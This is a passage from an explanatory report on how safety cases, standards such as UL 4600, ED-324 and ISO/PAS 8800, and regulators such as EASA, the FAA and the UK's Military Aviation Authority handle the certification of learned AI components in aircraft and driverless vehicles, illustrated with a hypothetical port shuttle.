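*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard gives criteria for assessing a safety case but leaves its form to the developer. It covers topics that a team focused on its neural network might neglect, such as maintenance, tool qualification and people who interact with the vehicle without driving it. UL says the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Similarly, in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled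 Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list the kinds of evidence that a learned component in an aircraft needs, but leave the question of how much is enough to a future revision.

UL 4600 also makes field data part of the case, through safety performance indicators. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt and the developer must investigate, even if nobody has been hurt. Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, devotes a chapter of his guidebook on the standard to these indicators.

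The shuttle's top-level claim would be a poor indicator, since ten shuttles that just meet the limit would cause one serious injury in 200 years. The claim for the detector would be a much better one, because the shuttle can save the images whenever the laser scanner finds an object in its path that the camera network has not reported. Someone can then check whether the object was a person.

Ten shuttles have about 100,000 encounters a year. Suppose the developer reviews the number of misses after every 10,000 encounters, about every five weeks, and sets the threshold at 17. A detector exactly at its limit would miss ten people per review period on average and reach the threshold in about 3 per cent of reviews. A detector that missed twice as many people would reach it in 78 per cent of reviews. However, the indicator can't count people whom the scanner also misses, such as the person lying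 on the ground.

Compliance with UL 4600 involves a self-audit and an independent assessment. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the assessor may be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. Companies that comply receive no special certificate and don't have to announce their compliance. A port that wants to rely on a claim of compliance should therefore ask who did the assessment and what they found. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents UL 4600 as a complement to older road-vehicle standards, which it describes as insufficient on their own for highly automated driving.

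### Keeping the argument up to date

A classical safety case changes little between design revisions. In a January 2026 study, Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue that this is not true for generative AI. The classical list of failure modes depends on a specification, but developers discover many of a generative model's abilities and weaknesses only after training. They may also have no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier can change the model without notice.

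The shuttle's developer can avoid the supplier problem by storing a fixed copy of the model on board. This does not remove the weaknesses that appear only after training, but the six permitted manoeuvres limit their consequences.

Lee and colleagues offer templates for building a safety case from standard types of claim, argument and evidence. A claim can be about a property, a constraint or a capability. They distinguish five types of argument, including comparison and risk-based reasoning, and seven families of evidence, from formal methods to field data. They also provide four reusable patterns, which cover discovery through evaluation, comparison without a known right answer, model updates, and decisions based on a threshold.

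A developer who argues by comparison only has to show that the new system is no worse than the old one. The port could compare the shuttle with its human drivers. But suppose those drivers have worked 200,000 hours without seriously injuring anyone. That record is consistent with a serious-injury rate of up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 150 times the shuttle's limit, so "no worse than our drivers" might permit far more harm than the port intends. The main case study from Lee and colleagues is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, which offers little evidence of how the patterns would work for a moving vehicle.

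Abeywickrama and colleagues propose continuous assurance, a way to keep the argument and the evidence together. Machine-readable labels link each claim to the proof, test or monitor that supports it. The software reopens a claim if a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or if the calculated confidence in the claim falls below a set level such as 0.95. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide what to redo first based on the estimated cost of new evidence and the importance of each claim.

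Suppose the port changes the colour of its safety vests. The developer could use the labels to find the affected claim about the detector, while the proof about stopping distance would stay valid. This could save a lot of work, since Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found maintaining safety cases to be largely manual, costly and error-prone. So far they have built only the design phase. Their software automatically rewrites parts of the argument when the results from one of their two verification tools change, but an engineer has to link the results from the other by hand. This kind of automation also works only for assumptions that someone has written down.

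### Criticisms of safety cases

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists several criticisms of assurance cases from researchers and practitioners, including confirmation bias. Leveson, who developed STPA, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

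Defeaters partly address this objection because they make the search for problems part of the argument. But a developer who lists the defeaters may choose doubts that are easy to answer. It would be better to have someone who gains nothing from approval write the list, and to record which doubts came from outside the development team.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the work became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave called for an end to such "paper safety". He recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, and writing them so that the people who operate the equipment can understand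 and use them.

This is a danger for learned components because a developer can produce all 34 AMLAS documents without asking whether the staged approaches resemble conditions at the port. A long case also makes it harder for a reviewer to find the few judgments its conclusion depends on. The shuttle's developer could put the tree, its assumptions and its residual doubts on two pages and keep the test records separately.

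Another criticism is that nobody can calculate how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of three claims can be at least 85 per cent sure that all three are true. With 30 such claims, that minimum falls to zero, and if the doubts are independent, the assessor should be only 21 per cent sure that all 30 are true. Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods, but in 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that these can give implausible results and saw little evidence that any would be trustworthy in practice. A threshold such as 0.95 for reopening a claim is therefore useful for prompting a review, but an authority should not treat it as a measured probability. For the shuttle, it makes more sense to report test results as numbers and the remaining doubts in words.

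All these safeguards depend on reviewers noticing faulty arguments, and there is little published evidence on how often they do. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined three real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning in them. This suggests that flaws can remain in finished safety cases, but it doesn't show how often reviewers catch them.

A developer could estimate how many flaws reviewers miss by planting some in a copy of the safety case. If reviewers find 14 of 20 planted flaws, their detection rate is about 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 46 to 88 per cent. If they also find seven real flaws, there were probably about ten, so about three were missed. The estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful when the flaw is an omission. A reviewer could check every line of the shuttle's tree and still overlook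 the standing passenger, because no line mentions one.

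## What regulators accept today

Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet issued final rules written for learned components. Applicants work from draft guidance, agree on the evidence project by project, and start with functions that can do little harm. Rules for driverless cars differ more between Europe and the United States. A European authority examines a driverless car before anyone can sell it, while the American federal regulator normally acts after something has gone wrong.

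### Learning assurance

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing requirements to code. Under the definition quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise well enough to new data, and be robust. In an early account quoted in Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was to guarantee that training on sampled data carries over to operational data the network has never seen.

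Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other with tests at each level. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. To complete the learning V for the shuttle's detector, the developer would write requirements for the network and its data, collect and check the images, train the network, and test it on separate images. The developer would then convert the trained network for the onboard computer, check that it still performs as well there, and test it within the vehicle.

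The check in the middle of the W separates training errors from errors introduced when the model is converted. If the detector's failure to spot people first appeared in the final vehicle tests, the developer could not easily tell which kind of error had caused it. Ordinary software tests would not identify the cause, because they check the code that does the arithmetic. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that after integrating the implemented model into the larger system, engineers have to compare it with the trained one.

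EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training process. An applicant who claims that the process reliably produces a safe model has to qualify the training tools. Otherwise, the evidence can focus on the fixed model installed in the aircraft. This helps because a second training run would produce different weights. If the onboard computer or its software changes, the applicant has to analyse which evidence still applies.

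The operational design domain serves many of the purposes that requirements serve elsewhere. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. One suggested method divides the range of conditions into boxes, then checks whether each box contains enough data and whether the model is stable there. With ten intervals per condition, six conditions produce a million boxes and twelve produce a trillion, most of which would never contain an image. The paper calls providing evidence of completeness a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many dimensions.

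Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. An applicant therefore has to persuade EASA both that the chosen method is adequate and that the result is good.

### Levels of AI and the limits of 2025

EASA also sorts applications by how much they leave to the human user. EASA (2026) described the levels in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September:

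| Level | What the AI does | Role of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct contact with the AI |
| 1 | Helps with information or a decision | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically | Oversees the AI |
| 3 | Carries out automated operations | Intervenes rarely or never in real time |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on what a failure could cause. A display that guides a pilot to a runway might be only level 1 because the pilot decides, but wrong guidance in fog could contribute to a crash. EASA says a human "in the loop" needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

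In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA would initially accept only offline supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. EASA would not accept learned items at assurance levels A or B. It cited limited operating experience and the lack of accepted techniques, and expected to revisit the limits as techniques improved.

Under these limits, the shuttle's brake controller would go through the conventional process. The detector's technology would qualify because it is a frozen network trained on labelled images. But missing a person can cause a death, which puts the detector at level B or higher unless EASA accepted a monitor as a reason for a lower level. The language model's technology would not qualify, regardless of its level.

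EASA also expects some explanation of how a component reaches its results, with different levels of detail for pilots and engineers. If nobody can fully understand the model's internal logic, applicants can add other safety measures. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as calling "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, that would exclude most deep networks, including ones whose outputs a pilot can easily check. EASA's approach seems better suited to a small advisory system, but the pilots' objection is stronger for a system whose output the crew has no time to question.

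### From the 2025 proposal to the 2026 paper

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI for later.

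The November proposal is general, and EASA planned a second notice to apply its requirements to particular parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the intended year. EASA's list of recent work for the September 2026 conference included the first notice but not the second. That month, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described EASA as moving towards aviation-specific rules. Applicants at that point had no final text to comply with.

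EASA's technical work has moved faster than its rulemaking. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, open for comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers level 3 applications, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

Regulators can allow reinforcement learning without allowing aircraft that learn in flight, because developers can train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and freeze its weights before installation. The resulting controller is as fixed as a network trained on labelled images. It is harder to assess because its actions determine which situations it meets, so no fixed set of labelled examples represents its task.

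mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay, summarises the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03. The essay distinguishes operations in which a remote person steps in after an alert from those with nobody involved. For oversight without a person, EASA discusses an independent system that emulates a watchful human. The shuttle, which can call a control room, is closer to the remote case. An independent overseer could resemble a runtime monitor, but emulating a human's judgment would be much harder than checking a stopping distance.

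The same essay describes a possible scheme in which an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one. EASA would exclude the most catastrophic failure conditions, set a floor, and have a dedicated board judge each case. The idea is attractive for a system that warns pilots about collisions they would otherwise miss, but the applicant has to show the benefit before the system has much experience in service. The essay mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside normal operations and gathers data, as one way to begin.

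EASA's concept paper is not a rule, and according to the essay, EASA says it is not yet definitive or detailed guidance either. An applicant therefore cannot insist that EASA accept any of these ideas.

### Random output and language models

Regulators have said less about random output than the common argument against certification suggests. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, includes among the challenges to address people's limited understanding of how machine-learning applications behave, given their "stochastic origin" and complexity. The phrase refers to training, which usually starts from random weights, not to how the frozen model runs.

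EASA's Issue 02 applies only to machine learning, including deep learning. EASA classed generative AI that uses large language models as "hybrid AI", which it left for later issues. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide deck by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, also lists language models as an example of hybrid AI, alongside systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The term does not specify temperature settings or repeatability.

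According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 brings language models into scope and would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The developer probably lacks the training data for a bought model like the shuttle's, so the rules would restrict what a failure can cause. The shuttle's developer might get such a model accepted for announcing stops to passengers long before getting one accepted for choosing manoeuvres.

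The essay also says that EASA concedes nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, because there are too many possible inputs. EASA aims to keep uncertainty bounded and managed. It treats the declared operating domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace an output to a rule can at least establish that the system was working in conditions it was designed for.

A declared domain gives a reviewer less information than traceability does. If the system gives a wrong answer in light rain at 4 m/s, inside that domain, the reviewer knows that the error counts against the developer but not what caused it. The declared domain is useful when the developer also measures performance throughout it and knows when the vehicle is about to leave it.

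Language models may enter aviation sooner as engineering tools. In its September paper, EASA says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A language model could then propose test cases that differ on every run, provided engineers check the cases they keep. The FAA took the same position in its 2003 order.

### A standard that stops at level C

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International is writing ED-324, also called ARP6983, to give Europe and North America a common process. The committee was formed in 2019 and has members from industry, universities and the authorities. Its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe the seventh draft, which covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards. Developers may not use the draft if the hazard analysis calls for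 anything stricter than level C.

Level C corresponds to major failure conditions, so the ceiling excludes functions whose failure could directly cause a fatal accident. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The committee presents the ceiling as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and that protection holds even if the uncertainties are larger than expected.

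The draft treats one or more models, together with the programs that prepare their inputs and process their outputs, as a single unit called a "machine learning constituent". For the shuttle, that unit would include both the program that resizes camera images and the network that detects people. This is sensible because a fault in resizing could make a good network miss everyone.

The committee's slides state that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of error. On that reading, a detector that is allowed to miss one person in 1,000 is correct even when it misses someone, as long as it stays within that limit. A stochastic model could meet the same kind of definition. The draft excludes models that keep learning, but it does not exclude models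 with probabilistic requirements.

The schedule for ED-324 has slipped. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. By June, slides from ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, listed publication for the end of 2026. In October, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, and the committee intends to cover more techniques in a second issue.

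According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that the draft standard would come too late for its own rulemaking, and the FAA objected that it focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA's objection is more fundamental. A careful process can still produce a poor network, while a test of the finished network can miss a weakness that a careful process would have prevented, such as a gap in the training images. Ideally, a developer would have evidence from both.

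### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. It wants applicants to use existing certification methods where they are adequate and to develop new ones only where they are not. For a novel problem, the FAA and the applicant record their agreement in an issue paper. This approach is slower for each applicant, but it lets the FAA see real designs before it writes general rules.

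In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants are expected to turn these into requirements and show that the deployed system meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the definitions. The questions in the last column are invented and concern a network that recommends cruising altitudes.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Question for the altitude network |
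|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | How far are its altitudes from the reference values? |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs, inside and outside its domain | What does it recommend for an aircraft heavier than any in the data? |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | How large is the error on an average flight? |
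| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How sure can engineers be of that error figure? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Does one extra knot of wind move the altitude by 4,000 feet? |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover the valid input values | Are there flights with strong tailwinds and low weight? |

The measures on the FAA's list work for a stochastic model if testers adjust how they measure sensitivity. Sensitivity compares the outputs for two slightly different inputs, but a model that samples at random may give different outputs for the same input. A tester would have to run each input many times and compare the distributions of outputs. The other measures need no adjustment because they already allow for error.

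The FAA's definition of "unintended behaviour" is less helpful because it covers only outputs for inputs outside the operational design domain. If a detector misses a person on a clear day, well inside its domain, its developer did not intend that either, but under the FAA's terms the miss would count towards the expected error. A developer who looked for unintended behaviour only at the edges of the domain would therefore overlook it.

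### Collins Aerospace's cruise-level adviser

The FAA's leading example is the Recommended Cruise Level function from Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best altitude to a pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Because the function only advises, Collins and the FAA put it at assurance level D, the level for minor failure conditions.

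Collins first gave the FAA a white paper on the network's design, purpose and operational design domain. The paper also described how Collins collected and selected the data, which tools and settings it used for training, and how the trained model performed against its accuracy and reliability requirements. The FAA then agreed on how such evidence could demonstrate compliance. The approved issue paper applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular equipment.

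The choice of function made this much easier than certifying a pedestrian detector. Presumably, engineers could run the older algorithm to find out what the network should recommend for any input. The inputs are numbers with physical meanings, and a poor recommendation would normally waste fuel. Collins also froze the model after training. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Collins engineer Kyle Ford as saying on a panel, "Same input, same output every time." The case shows that a neural network's lack of readable requirements need not stop an application at level D, but it does not test how the FAA would treat random output or image inputs for which no formula gives the right answer.

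Ford said that the altitude function was deliberately modest because the goal was to test the certification path, and that working with the FAA for more than a year had proved certification was possible. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, also conclude that existing processes can certify such algorithms. However, an approved issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance, not whether a finished product complies. Neither account reports a product approval for the function.

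The European record is similar. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework would make a first certification possible in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, through special conditions and agreements for individual projects. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no such approval, but it was not a register of approved products, so the omission is only weak evidence that none had been granted. Still, the Collins agreement does not establish that a neural network has already received full approval.

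### The British military position

The UK's Military Aviation Authority issued its notice on AI on 10 October 2025. The Authority considers AI conceptually the same as any other development approach, since the applicant must supply enough evidence of the right type for the required level of assurance. But it sees significant differences from traditional software in low-level requirements and their verification. It says these differences can create risks that are hard to quantify, and that the safety case should include the uncertainty in any estimate of them.

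According to the notice, deterministic testing of correct performance in all foreseeable operating conditions is infeasible for AI, "as with conventional complex" programmable equipment, and testing is no substitute for appropriate development assurance. Because an aircraft's conventional software has the same limitation, it is not grounds for singling out neural networks. The comparison does not justify accepting a network, however, since networks lack much of the development evidence that makes up for limited testing in conventional software.

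Where suitable standards do not exist, or the AI's unpredictability prevents compliance, the authority still expects a safety case. Applicants should gather evidence from trials, tests and analysis, then keep looking for evidence that the system is *not* safe once it is in service. They should acknowledge that anomalous behaviour may occur and reduce its consequences. For the shuttle, the monitor and the reports of objects the camera network missed would be evidence of this kind.

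The authority also allows applicants to compare the AI with what it replaces, including human decision-making. If the existing performance target is still acceptable, the applicant may be able to argue that the new system is at least equivalent overall. That can be easier than justifying a new target, provided someone has measured how well the people being replaced performed.

### Frozen models and later updates

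EASA's early limits, the FAA's roadmap, the ED-324 draft and the British notice all favour a model that stays fixed after deployment. Test evidence describes one set of weights, so a model whose weights changed during every journey would soon be an untested component. The British authority warns of significant certification problems for adaptive systems with safety functions. For military drones that do not need certification, it suggests manual overrides, "kill" switches and limits on operation.

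A certified model need not stay fixed permanently. On the panel with Ford, Jean-Guillaume Durand of the aircraft developer Joby Aviation hoped that trained models could be updated periodically without full recertification, but said regulators and industry still have to define how this would work. The shuttle's developer would face the same question if it retrained the detector to find crouching people.

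### Who checks a driverless vehicle on the road

Many countries apply or copy the UN's vehicle rules. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, with a vote planned for June. The draft has one version for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type and another for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

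The table compares that draft with the EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (which covers Great Britain), and US federal practice.

| | Who makes the safety case | Who checks it | Safety required | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft | Manufacturer | Approval authority, through audits and tests, where type approval applies | No unreasonable risk, with a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark | Manufacturer manages changes and monitors vehicles in service |
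| EU | Manufacturer, as a documented safety concept | National approval authority | No unreasonable risk compared with similar human-driven services | Authority must approve changes that affect the approval |
| Great Britain | Company seeking authorisation; regulations are to settle the evidence | Secretary of State | Safety principles must aim at least for the level of careful and competent human drivers | The company stays responsible; the minister can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |
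| United States, federal | Nobody has a general duty to make one | Nobody before sale | Vehicle safety standards, and no defect that poses an unreasonable risk | No prior approval; a recall if the update repairs a safety defect |

The British government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027 and to run pilot schemes before then. In the United States, federal standards cover matters such as brakes and crash protection, but none tests how well software drives. A manufacturer that wants to omit controls the standards require can apply for an exemption, normally for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. States can require their own permits. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes and can investigate defects, as it did over how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses.

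The EU regulation is the only one of the four to suggest a number. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a vehicle on the market, but allows manufacturers to justify other measures. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the American death rate for 2013 was about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the European figure is a little over a third of that. To demonstrate it by the zero-failure rule, a fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have to run for four years without a death. A manufacturer must make its case before it has such a record, so the authority also examines the design, the tests and how the company manages safety.

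"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than average driving. Suppose reckless or drunk drivers cover 10 per cent of all miles and cause 40 per cent of injuries. The other drivers cause 60 per cent of injuries over 90 per cent of the miles, so their injury rate is two-thirds of the average. If the average is 77 injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet with 60 would beat the average but still do worse than the careful drivers' 51. Regulators would have to agree on which drivers count as careful before anyone could use this comparison.

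Every approach has a weakness in handling software updates. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, manufacturers must have an audited system for managing updates, and the authority must consider changes that affect the vehicle's approval. But manufacturers can report only the effects they recognise. The link between Waymo's new prediction method and its school bus violations, for example, was easy to miss.

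### ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems, including software errors. Engineers assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest, whereas in aviation A is the strictest. The level depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation occurs, and whether the people involved could avoid harm. Without a driver, that last factor does much less to lower the level.

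The standard suits the shuttle's brake controller and the detector's chip, but a detector can miss a person even when every circuit and line of code works as intended. ISO 21448 covers such gaps in intended performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, including component requirements, suitable data, a safety argument, and monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document ISO can publish before it has the agreement needed for a full international standard.

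A manufacturer can use ISO documents to structure its work, and an authority can treat compliance with them as evidence, but the documents do not approve a vehicle. ELISA's slides also mention ISO 22440, which covers AI and functional safety more generally and was still a draft in June 2026. It is due to include an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### What takes the place of a complete list of failures

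Aviation regulators make up for the missing list mainly by limiting what the component may do. They ask for a declared operating domain, data that cover it, and measured performance inside it, and they confine early systems to functions whose failure causes limited harm. If the cruise-level adviser fails for an unforeseen reason, the pilot can reject its advice and still has an altitude to fly at, so the protection does not depend on knowing why the adviser failed. As a result, aviation has so far learned little about certifying learned components whose failures could kill.

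Road regulators already have to deal with those failures, because a vehicle that doesn't detect a pedestrian can kill them at any practical speed. In type-approval systems, regulators accept an assessed safety case, tests of selected scenarios and comparison with human drivers, followed by reports from vehicles in service. Federal regulators in the United States rely much more on the in-service reports. They can act on a failure that no analyst anticipated, but usually only after it has happened on a public road.

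A detector that misses people in yellow vests shows how each substitute can fail. An aviation-style grid of light, rain, distance and speed would look complete, but it would not reveal the flaw unless someone had included clothing as a condition. A road-style reporting system could reveal it whatever conditions the developer had chosen, but only after someone in a yellow vest had stepped in front of the vehicle.
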